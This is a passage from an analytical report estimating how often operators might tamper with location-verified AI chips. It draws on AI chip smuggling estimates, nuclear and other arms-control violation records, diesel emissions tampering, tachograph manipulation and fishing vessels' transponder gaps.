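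The highest figures come from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China account for more than 1.5 gigawatts of power demand, excluding models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, which implies one kilowatt each. If each chip accounts for two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the number falls to 750,000.

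Trade statistics are another source that does not depend on known cases. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The servers' average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many of them contain AI chips, and *No Red Flags* estimates the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many in one year as Epoch AI's median for the whole period through 2025. However, the trade category also includes ordinary servers, so some of the $11 billion may be legal.

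*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' records of server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At the same prices, the difference would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

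Documented shipments add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought over about six months. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. In June, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Malaysia later intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). A verifier who counted only seizures and documented shipments would miss nearly all of the smuggling that the larger estimates imply.

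Nvidia has long disputed that smuggling is a serious problem, and according to Grunewald, Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of any AI chip smuggling. Huang has since told senators that it happens, so the remaining dispute is about scale. Nvidia says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found in them. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the simplified estimate at a 25% detection rate would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100-equivalents.

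Other evidence since April points the other way. Grunewald relays a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know the executive. That is more than the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's database. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 were among Megaspeed's own purchases, but if the allegation is true and most of these chips moved before 2026, the database may have missed many large cases.

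### Inspectors and replica servers

Most smuggling in these estimates required no tampering, because the chips had no location check to defeat. A smuggler could hide the cargo, as in both Malaysian seizures, where the shippers declared the servers as ordinary components. A company that keeps buying chips faces a harder problem, because its suppliers may send auditors to confirm that the earlier purchases are still in place.

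The replica servers in the Super Micro case are the clearest alleged example of a buyer deceiving such auditors. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment of the three men in March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the alleged deception happened in a customer's warehouses, and that further allegations cover the period before a Commerce Department check in December 2025.

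One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when the charges became public. Sun's plea is evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not prove the allegations against the other two.

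Physical checks have had problems in other cases. Epoch AI cites a broker calling himself William, whose $120 million order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch's database nonetheless lists the order as a case of diversion. Grunewald reports that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators in the Megaspeed audit, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, and the discrepancy does not show that anyone deceived Nvidia's inspectors.

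Using replica servers to fool an audit is closer to tampering than falsifying a customs label is. Audits and electronic location checks are both meant to confirm that a particular chip is still where the buyer said it would be, and a buyer who fakes either one has decided to deceive the verifier while continuing the relationship. But copying a label onto a replica takes far less skill than extracting a signing key from a chip, so some companies willing to stage an audit would be unable to fake a signed location report.

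### From chips to operators

The 3% share of world computing power can't serve as a prior for operators, because smuggling schemes vary so much in size. Six companies would account for all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate if each smuggled 80,000, roughly the number in the Super Micro case. It would take about 260 companies if each smuggled 1,776, the number in a case against Hao Global.

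Counting diverters directly is more useful. Epoch AI classifies seven of its twelve cases as diversion alone, meaning the evidence concerns chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The other five also involve resale in China, and several involve individual brokers. Seven is therefore a rough count of the known operators, although the cases range from a guilty plea to unproven suspicion. The chief executive of Aperia, one of the companies, has pleaded not guilty.

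With the same corrections as before, the estimate is about 22 diverters (80% of seven, divided by a 25% detection rate). A detection rate of 60% gives 9, and a rate of 10% gives 56. The true number of companies may be higher because the 25% applies to the volume of chips. Large schemes attract more attention, so investigators have probably found a smaller share of companies than of chips. A reasonable range is 10 to 100 diverters, with a central figure of 25.

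The number of potential diverters is harder to establish. A search in December 2026 found no published count of companies outside the United States and China that buy data-centre AI chips. The following table gives rates for assumed totals of 500, 2,000 and 5,000 such companies, with each diverter assumed to be active in both 2024 and 2025. If each was active in only one of those years, the rates would be half as high.

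| Buyers | 10 diverters | 25 diverters | 100 diverters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |

The 20% figure, which assumes 100 diverters among 500 buyers, is probably too high. If there are 100 diverters, most of them are small, and a count that includes small diverters should include small honest buyers too. That would put the number of buyers well above 500. Excluding that case, the rate of diversion is between 0.2% and 5% per operator-year, with a central estimate of about 1.3%.

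This rate is an average over very different places. If 20 of the 25 diverters were among 200 buyers in Southeast Asia, the rate there would be 10%, and the rate among the other 1,800 buyers would be about 0.3%. A verifier could use a separate prior for each region, but smugglers shift routes in response to enforcement. Sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025, according to people in the trade cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026). The United States has since imposed licence requirements on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports. These rules may push more smuggling into countries that had low rates in 2024 and 2025.

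Smuggling rates also change with demand. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came after April 2025, when the US restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the next three months. A prior based on a two-year average would have been too low during those months.

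### What smugglers would do about a location check

The 1.3% figure is a rate of diversion without mandatory location checks. To estimate a rate of tampering from it, a verifier needs to know what the same companies would do if their chips had to report their location.

Some companies would stop smuggling if chips' locations were checked. A company with a legitimate cloud business could lose its supply of chips if it were caught, and a location check would probably expose it sooner than an occasional audit. CNAS recommends location verification partly because it would identify both the missing chips and the exporters responsible for them. A company that exists only to buy and forward chips has less to lose, because it can complete one large order and close before anyone investigates.

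For such a company, the easiest response is to keep the chips offline. The verifier will mark a smuggled chip as missing if it never responds to the landmark server, but the chip can still run AI models on an isolated network in China unless it has a kill switch. Keeping a chip offline doesn't require altering it, so a rise in smuggling could produce many more alarms without much more tampering.

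Tampering makes more sense for a company that wants to divert chips and keep buying. It needs its old chips to appear to be in the right place, just as the customer in the Super Micro case allegedly needed its warehouses to look full. Some of the necessary hardware skills already exist. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage components from broken GPUs and modify banned ones by hand. Defeating a signed location check is a different task, but a smuggler would not have to build a hardware workshop from scratch.

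Chinese companies can also rent remote access to chips instead of smuggling them. Estimates by Grunewald and Epoch AI, which cover different periods, suggest that remote access supplies at least half as much computing power as smuggling, and perhaps nearly as much. According to Patel and colleagues, the House has passed a bill known as RASA that would restrict remote access. If it became law, some current renters might turn to smuggling, and some of those would have a reason to tamper with the chips.

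The cases allow only a crude estimate of the share of diverters who would tamper. Prosecutors have accused one group among the seven alleged diverters of systematically deceiving inspectors, which is about 14%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 58%. The true share could be higher than 14% because some of the seven may never have faced an inspection, or lower because an electronic check is harder to defeat. A range of 5% to 50% is a judgment that allows for both possibilities.

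Multiplying the central diversion rate of 1.3% by 14% gives a tampering rate of about 0.2% per operator-year, or 1 in 500. The lowest figures (0.2% and 5%) give 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, and the highest (5% and 50%) give 2.5%, or 1 in 40. The number of buyers would be the easiest input to improve, because Nvidia and the server makers already have sales records.

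## Arms control treaties: how often states have cheated

The smuggling estimate describes companies, but under an agreement between governments to limit AI development, the chip operator might be a state or a company acting on a state's orders. The best evidence on how often states cheat comes from arms control. For one treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), enough information is public to count both the violations and the years in which states could have committed them.

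The NPT took effect in 1970 and bars every member except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The other members must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to carry out inspections and accounting checks on all their nuclear material. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can find it in "non-compliance" and must then report it to the UN Security Council.

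### Six states, seven findings

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, lists six states that the IAEA has reported for non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). Iran's date is the year it was reported to the Security Council. Goldschmidt (2009), who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the Board had already found Iran non-compliant in September 2005.

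The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on June 12, 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Board resolutions from June 2020 onwards had pressed Iran for answers without making a formal finding. Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025) reports that the new finding cited many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but this appears to be a mix-up with a resolution passed that month. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, describes that resolution as a demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council.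 That vote acted on the 2025 finding and is not counted separately, so the total is seven findings against six states.

The states that could have cheated are those that have had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. At the end of 2024, 184 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had one in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Adding North Korea, which had such an agreement before it built its weapons, brings the total to 185. The IAEA's higher figure of 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025 includes nuclear-armed states with narrower agreements. Six of 185 is 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 6.9%.

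Calculating a yearly rate also requires knowing how long each state spent under safeguards. The IAEA's model agreement dates from 1972. According to the European Union's diplomatic service, Guinea and Somalia brought their agreements into force in 2026, which raises the current number of states with agreements in force to 186. If that number grew steadily from zero at the start of 1972 to 186 at the end of 2026, it averaged 93 over 55 years, for a total of about 5,100 state-years. Seven findings in 5,100 state-years is a rate of 0.14% a year, or 1 in 730, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.28%. States did not join at an even pace, but a true total of 4,000 or 7,000 state-years would change the rate by only about a quarter.

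Seven violations in 5,100 state-years is the rate at which new cases appear. The operator-year rate also covers the later years of a violation, so one that lasts eight years should count eight times. The failures in the 2025 finding on Iran went back six years, and Goldschmidt describes Libya as working on an undeclared weapons programme "for many years". If the seven violations lasted eight years on average, states were in breach for 56 of the 5,100 state-years, or 1.1%. The smuggling estimate of 1.3% also counted diverters once for each year they were active. The 1.1% already accounts for duration, so a verifier converting it to a prior per chip should not multiply by duration again.

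### Paperwork, secret experiments and bombs

The IAEA's member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Carlson interprets it as a material breach of a safeguards agreement, which includes refusing to cooperate as well as diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's Board can act simply because the agency can't verify that a state has diverted nothing, and the usual standard of proof is that diversion is more likely than not. Alvira (2026) warns in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that a finding of non-compliance therefore doesn't confirm a secret weapons programme.

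Politics also affects the count of non-compliance cases. In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that it had discovered unreported laboratory experiments, which according to the IAEA's report involved uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. Egypt had failed to report imported uranium and several small experiments. Goldschmidt considers both cases non-compliance in effect and attributes the Board's leniency towards South Korea partly to political considerations. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) lists eight cases, five of which are considered serious. The three less serious cases are South Korea, Egypt and Romania.

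The table shows how the rate changes with the definition. The second and third rows count Iran twice.

| What counts as cheating | Cases | Share of 185 states | New cases per state-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapons programme beyond serious dispute (Iraq, North Korea, Libya) | 3 | 1.6% | 0.06% | 0.01% to 0.17% |
| A formal finding by the Board | 7 | 3.2% | 0.14% | 0.06% to 0.28% |
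| A formal finding, or undeclared activity in Findlay's list | 9 | 4.3% | 0.18% | 0.08% to 0.33% |

The three rates differ by a factor of three, which is less than the uncertainty in any one of them. Counting missing paperwork as a violation makes a larger difference. At the end of 2024, three NPT members (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia) still had no safeguards agreement in force, although the treaty gives new members 18 months to conclude one. Nobody suspects these three of building a bomb, but including them puts 1.6% of states in breach in a single year, more than the 1.1% for all the violations the Board has found.

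Late reports are a similar problem. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare relevant chemicals and facilities every year, and the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, tracks who has filed, as in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Under the Chip Security Act, a company might likewise send its inventory statement a month late. A verifier who recorded this as tampering would soon have a high base rate, even if nobody had tampered with a chip.

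The current dispute with Iran shows how hard it can be to classify a missing report. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and it has not accounted for its enriched uranium. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" because of the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association. Damage would explain why inspectors can't enter some buildings, but not why Iran hasn't provided updated reports on its material.

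### Weaker checks and stronger temptation

Other treaties have had much worse records among the states that mattered most. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors, alongside the United States and Britain, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe it in their 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Counting the Soviet Union as one violator among today's almost 190 members therefore understates the rate of cheating among the states that mattered most.

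Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. Unlike most members, Syria joined to avoid the strikes, and its government was fighting a civil war in which it had already found the weapons useful.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia secretly built and deployed one, the SSC-8, which led the United States to withdraw in 2019, according to The Washington Times (2020). Russia denied that the missile's range violated the treaty. The treaty was in force for 31 years, or 62 state-years for its two main parties. If Russia was in breach for the last ten of those years,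 violations occurred in 16% of state-years, about 15 times the NPT figure.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, before the alleged violation. New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed inspections throughout its early years. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that in 2021 the US State Department certified that Russia was complying with New START, despite some "implementation-related questions". Russia therefore appears to have violated the treaty that no longer had inspections while complying with the one that did. This fits the view that inspections deter cheating, though Russia may have wanted the banned missile more than it wanted extra long-range warheads. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, so a state that no longer wants checks may refuse them openly instead of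 cheating.

The U.S. State Department publishes a yearly assessment of how well states comply with these agreements. The latest edition found in a December 2026 search is *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Its scope is wider than that of the IAEA Board's list. For example, its NPT chapter has an entry for Myanmar, which the Board has never found in non-compliance. An entry is not necessarily an accusation, but the department often does accuse states of violations. In the 2022 edition, it judged that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to uphold the Chemical Weapons Convention (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). That is four of the convention's 193 members, or 2.1%, for a single year.

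These are the judgments of one party, the United States, which also assesses its own compliance in the opening chapter. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise". Russia had an obvious motive, but American critics have made a similar complaint. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The United States has better intelligence than the IAEA, so its list may include real violations that the Board missed, but it also has an incentive to accuse rivals and protect allies. A verifier could use the 2.1% to check the rate from Board findings, but not to replace it.

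### Which states are the right comparison?

Any state belongs to many groups with different rates of cheating. For Russia, the group could be all NPT members, nuclear powers, parties to treaties without inspections or parties to missile treaties with a rival. Choosing which group to use is known as the reference class problem, which goes back at least to John Venn's *The Logic of Chance* (1866). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the analyst still has to decide how much data makes them reliable.

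For the NPT, it is easy to justify leaving out states with little or no nuclear material, because they have little or nothing to divert. These are roughly half the states with comprehensive agreements, and they operate under a simplified protocol. Leaving them out roughly doubles the rate, from 1.1% of state-years in breach to about 2.2%. Similarly, a rate for governed chips should cover only operators that have enough chips to make cheating worthwhile.

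Narrowing the reference class further soon leaves too little data for a precise estimate. For example, a verifier could use the INF Treaty alone to estimate how often nuclear rivals begin to violate treaties with each other. One new violation in 62 state-years gives a rate of 1.6% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 9%. Adding New START's 30 state-years, which include no known secret violation, lowers the estimate to 1.1%. Hindsight can also bias the choice of treaties, since Russia's violation makes an analyst more likely to think of the INF Treaty.

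A compromise is to start from the broad class and update on the narrow one, as with the informative priors used for Fleet Intelligence. The NPT rate of new cases is 0.14% a year. If the verifier gives that rate the weight of 730 state-years, it counts as about one case, and adding the INF Treaty's one case in 62 state-years gives 2/792, or 0.25% a year. If the verifier thinks most NPT members are weak evidence about rival nuclear powers and gives the rate a weight of only 100 state-years, the estimate is 0.7%.

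### Why the observed rate is probably too low

Some cheating never comes to light. Findlay notes that the IAEA made only one special report about verification problems in its first 34 years. That report, in 1981, concerned plants in India and Pakistan, and the agency did not call the problems non-compliance. On the straight-line assumption, states had spent about 600 state-years under comprehensive agreements by the end of 1990 without a finding of non-compliance. Yet Iraq was running a large secret weapons programme during that period, which safeguards largely missed, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025).

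Several discoveries also depended on events outside the inspectors' control. The IAEA discovered Iraq's programme only after Iraq had lost a war. Libya disclosed its programme in 2003 when it decided to give it up, and South Korea reported its own experiments. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and Libya had not changed course, the list would probably be shorter, even though both states had cheated. States that began secret work and then abandoned it may never appear on any list.

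Inspections have improved since then. After Iraq, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in states that accept it. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both that protocol and a comprehensive agreement in force. Allison and Herzog argue that international monitoring kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War, but they don't measure those odds. Their model starts with detection at 50 and evasion at 20 on an abstract scale, chosen to illustrate an advantage for detection. An analyst therefore has to assume a detection rate, as with smuggling. If the Board has found half of all serious violations, the true rate is twice the observed one.

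Selection also lowers the rate of cheating, because states choose which treaties to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often sign agreements that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They were responding to observers who had taken high rates of compliance as evidence that treaties work without much enforcement. A treaty that required large sacrifices would create more temptation to cheat and would need stronger enforcement. Most NPT members sacrificed little by giving up nuclear weapons because they had no plan to build any.

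Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains that monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating may also reveal military secrets that help a rival plan an attack. States therefore reach agreements only when some level of monitoring can expose cheating without revealing too much. As a result, existing treaties tend to cover weapons that are comparatively easy to monitor, and cheating on them should be rarer than it would have been on the agreements states rejected. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, because its members agreed to it without inspections.

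Whether selection biases the rate depends on where the verifier applies it. With a future chip treaty, as with past treaties, governments that meant to cheat might refuse to sign, and negotiators might drop any limit they couldn't check. The rate from past treaties already reflects such choices, so correcting for them would make it too high. Foreign companies buying chips under the Chip Security Act would not negotiate the terms and would have to accept a security mechanism to get the chips. At least in how they came under the rule, they resemble Syria in 2013 more than a typical NPT member, so the treaty rate is probably too low for them.

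### From nuclear material to chips

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds significant similarities between verifying nuclear treaties and verifying AI treaties. In both, inspectors must check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, deal with well-resourced cheaters and track a national inventory of items with civilian and military uses. Baker expected states to be less willing to pay for expensive checks on AI, because AI security was a relatively low priority in 2023, but thought this might change as the risks became more pressing. Cheaper checks would catch less cheating, so states could cheat more often on a treaty that relied on them than they have on the NPT.

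A more recent objection, from *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that experts can independently validate the physical measurements behind existing arms control, but have no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they occur. This is a serious problem for a treaty about how AI models behave, but less so for governed chips, because inspectors can count the chips, open them and check their serial numbers against a register.

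The number of decision-makers is a bigger difference. A state might order many companies to cheat at once, which would make their behaviour highly correlated. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of cheating in a given year and would enlist 5 of its 50 chip operators. The average operator then has a 0.1% chance of tampering on the state's orders, but a verifier who catches one should suspect the other 49 much more. Companies may also cheat against their government's wishes. The smuggling cases are better evidence for that than the treaty record, which hardly covers it.

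The treaty record also contains more hiding than tampering. Iraq exploited undeclared sites and foreign procurement, and the cases against South Korea and Egypt consisted of unreported material and experiments. Goldschmidt's list of clear violations includes interference with safeguards equipment, which is closer to disabling a mechanism on a chip, but most of the known cases turned on what states failed to declare. The equivalent for AI is a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. If a quarter of cheating states would tamper with declared chips, the calculation for a state under a chip agreement is:

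| Step | Adjustment | Rate per operator-year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of NPT state-years in breach | 56 / 5,100 | 1.1% |
| Leave out states with little to divert | × 2 | 2.2% |
| Allow for undetected violations | × 2 | 4.4% |
| Count only tampering, not hiding | × 1/4 | 1.1% |

The adjustments happen to cancel out. The last two are judgments, and the plausible range for the rate is wide. The rate is about 0.07% if violations last five years instead of eight, only a tenth of cheaters tamper, and there is no correction for undetected cases or for states with little to divert. It is 8% if the INF Treaty's 16% is used and half of cheaters tamper.

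A verifier should use a rate towards the upper end of the range for an agreement between a few rival powers that limits something they badly want. The NPT average includes many states with no interest in nuclear weapons, whereas a chip treaty would need to bind the governments with the most to gain from AI. Cheating on chips may also bring benefits sooner than a nuclear programme, because a state could divert declared chips to a forbidden training run within weeks. Frequent inspections are a reason to use a lower rate. So is an easy legal exit, because a state that can openly suspend a treaty has less need to cheat in secret. The rate should also be lower if a state can easily buy chips outside the agreement, but only because the cheating would move to chips the verifier doesn't monitor.

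## Diesel emissions controls: how often owners disable devices they must carry

Most known treaty violations involved hiding something from inspectors. Diesel trucks provide evidence about physical tampering, because the law requires owners to keep pollution controls on their vehicles and many have removed them.

### Half a million pickup trucks

A modern diesel pickup has filters and catalysts that clean its exhaust, and a diagnostic system that alerts the driver when they fail. Some owners remove these controls to avoid the cost of maintaining them, and others do it to get more power or better fuel economy. The US Clean Air Act forbids this. An owner who removes or disables all the hardware, a "full delete", almost always also needs software that keeps the engine running normally and the warning lights off. Specialist companies sell this software.

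The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) uses sales records to estimate that 557,478 heavy diesel pickups had their emissions controls removed (a "full delete") from 2009 to 2019. That is 14.7% of the 3.8 million such pickups registered in 2016 that were from model year 2003 or later and so probably had controls to remove. According to DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020), this appears to be the first attempt in any country to quantify emissions tampering. It came about 17 years after trucks began carrying some of these controls.

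EPA could treat each sale as one truck because sellers protect the software against copying, typically by making each copy unlock for only one vehicle identification number. EPA's records showed 352,109 sales, and it extrapolated the other 205,369, or 37% of the total. When it had only distributors' figures for a product, it assumed that they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales, depending on how many other distributors offered the product, and scaled them up. Without the extrapolation, the estimated share of trucks tampered with falls from 14.7% to about 9%.

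The true share could be higher than 15%, because EPA had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew of and left out partial tampering, such as changing the engine software but keeping the filters. It could also be lower. Some buyers may never have installed the software, and the count covers eleven years of sales, while the 3.8 million is the fleet in a single year and leaves out trucks scrapped earlier or built later. EPA cautions that the report does not estimate how common tampering is.

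The total averages about 51,000 newly tampered trucks a year over eleven years, or 1.3% of the 2016 fleet. EPA assumes that trucks stay altered once their controls are disabled, so the share of altered trucks reaches about 15%. The operator-year rate includes continuing tampering, as in the treaty calculation, so 15% is the better match if most owners have one truck.

### Lighter penalties since January 2026

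EPA's count comes from a period when tampering could lead to criminal charges. On January 21, 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostics, and prosecutors received a memo with instructions to drop pending cases, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. CBS News traces the change to a July 2025 appeal by Tracy Coiteux, a convicted body-shop owner. Coiteux's lawyers argued that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so disabling it can only be a civil violation.

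The Justice Department cited efficient use of resources and "avoiding overcriminalization" when it ended criminal prosecutions over defeat devices, the products that disable emissions controls (National Law Review, *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering*, 2026). Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had treated these devices as a major enforcement area (E&E News, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*). In March, Rudy's Performance Parts, a company convicted in one of these cases, obtained an early end to its probation and relief from its unpaid criminal fines, according to its law firm, Sidley (2026).

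Civil penalties remain. In 2020, the maximum per tampered truck was $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer and $4,819 for an individual. Federal enforcement has mostly targeted the companies that make and sell defeat devices, so the change mainly lowers the risk of selling them. EPA's count stops in 2019 and doesn't reflect the change, so the 15% rate comes from a period of stricter enforcement than trucks face today.

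### Tachographs: ordinary checks and targeted ones

A tachograph is a device in a truck or bus that records when the driver drives and rests, so that inspectors can enforce limits on driving hours. In 2007 and 2008, EU countries found about 300,000 tachograph offences in nine million roadside checks, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). That rate of about 3% includes misuse such as driving on another driver's card, so physical manipulation was rarer.

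The same document relays a far higher figure, 10% to 20%, for UK checks. *HGVs* (2016), from the European road safety organisation ETSC, reports that German inspectors who examined 22,000 trucks specifically for their tachograph records in 2015 found signs of manipulation on 5,533, or one in four.

Selection or more thorough checks could explain the gap between 3% and 25%, and the two explanations imply very different base rates. If inspectors can recognise suspicious trucks, they will find more tampering than they would in a random sample. Going from 3% to 25% multiplies the odds by about 11, so selection alone would explain the gap if inspectors were 11 times as likely to stop a manipulated truck as an unmanipulated one. But an inspector who looks only at the tachograph may also notice what an ordinary check misses. If thoroughness explained the whole gap, the true rate would be at least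 25%, and ordinary checks would miss seven out of eight cases.

None of these figures comes from a purely random sample. The European Commission warns that inspectors may choose trucks by risk rating, so the results for checked vehicles can't simply be extended to the whole fleet. It conservatively assumes a 2% rate for tachograph offences and equates this with 45,000 vehicles, but 2% of the six million vehicles then fitted with tachographs would be 120,000.

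In November 2025, inspectors in 13 EU countries used remote screening and national databases to pick trucks instead of relying on random checks, trans.info reports. This should catch more offenders per stop, but the failure rate among stopped trucks will then mostly reflect how good the screening is. A chip verifier who wants a base rate should therefore also inspect some randomly chosen chips, using the sample sizes given for Fleet Intelligence, and keep those results separate from the targeted ones.

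Tachographs have also proved less secure than expected. Paper-disc tachographs were easy to falsify, and inspectors found about 70,000 frauds or attempts in a million vehicles checked in 2002, or 7%, according to the Chamber of Commerce of Maremma and Tirreno's *The tachograph*. Since 2006, new vehicles have had to carry a digital version, which enforcement officials widely regarded as tamper-proof. But according to a European Parliament summary, the Commission later found that manipulation was rising relative to other roadside offences and called for a more secure "smart" tachograph, which became mandatory in new vehicles from June 2019.

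### Ships that stop transmitting

Many fishing vessels carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, so researchers can see when a ship stops broadcasting. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) examined gaps in these signals from 2017 to 2019 in waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore. More than 40% of fishing vessels there had at least one gap that looked deliberate, and those gaps hid up to 6% of fishing vessels' activity.

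The 40% figure covers three years. The yearly rate would be about 13% if each of those vessels switched off its transponder in only one of the three years, and 40% if the same vessels did so every year. Neither rate measures rule-breaking, because the rules vary by country and vessel, and switching off AIS is often legal. Some crews do it to hide from pirates or to keep competitors away from a good fishing ground. Governments also require many vessels to carry a separate vessel monitoring system, which crews may not legally switch off and whose signals competitors can't receive. US trawlers off Alaska often disabled AIS while still covered by that system. The study did not measure how often crews disable the mandatory system, which would be a closer comparison for tampering with a governed chip.

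Welch and colleagues' method is more directly useful to a verifier who has stopped hearing from a chip. They discarded gaps in ships' transmissions that were shorter than 12 hours or in areas with poor satellite reception. They then used a simple rule based mainly on how regularly the ship had been transmitting before the gap, and tested it on gaps that another data provider had labelled. The rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of the innocent gaps, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate.

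That 86% depends on how common deliberate gaps were in the test. The published scores imply that about a third of the test gaps were deliberate and that the rule caught a little under half of those. If only 1% had been deliberate, the same rule would have been right about 11% of the time when it flagged a gap. A chip maker could likewise overestimate an alarm's reliability by testing it on a sample full of staged tampering.

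### Why owners tamper so often

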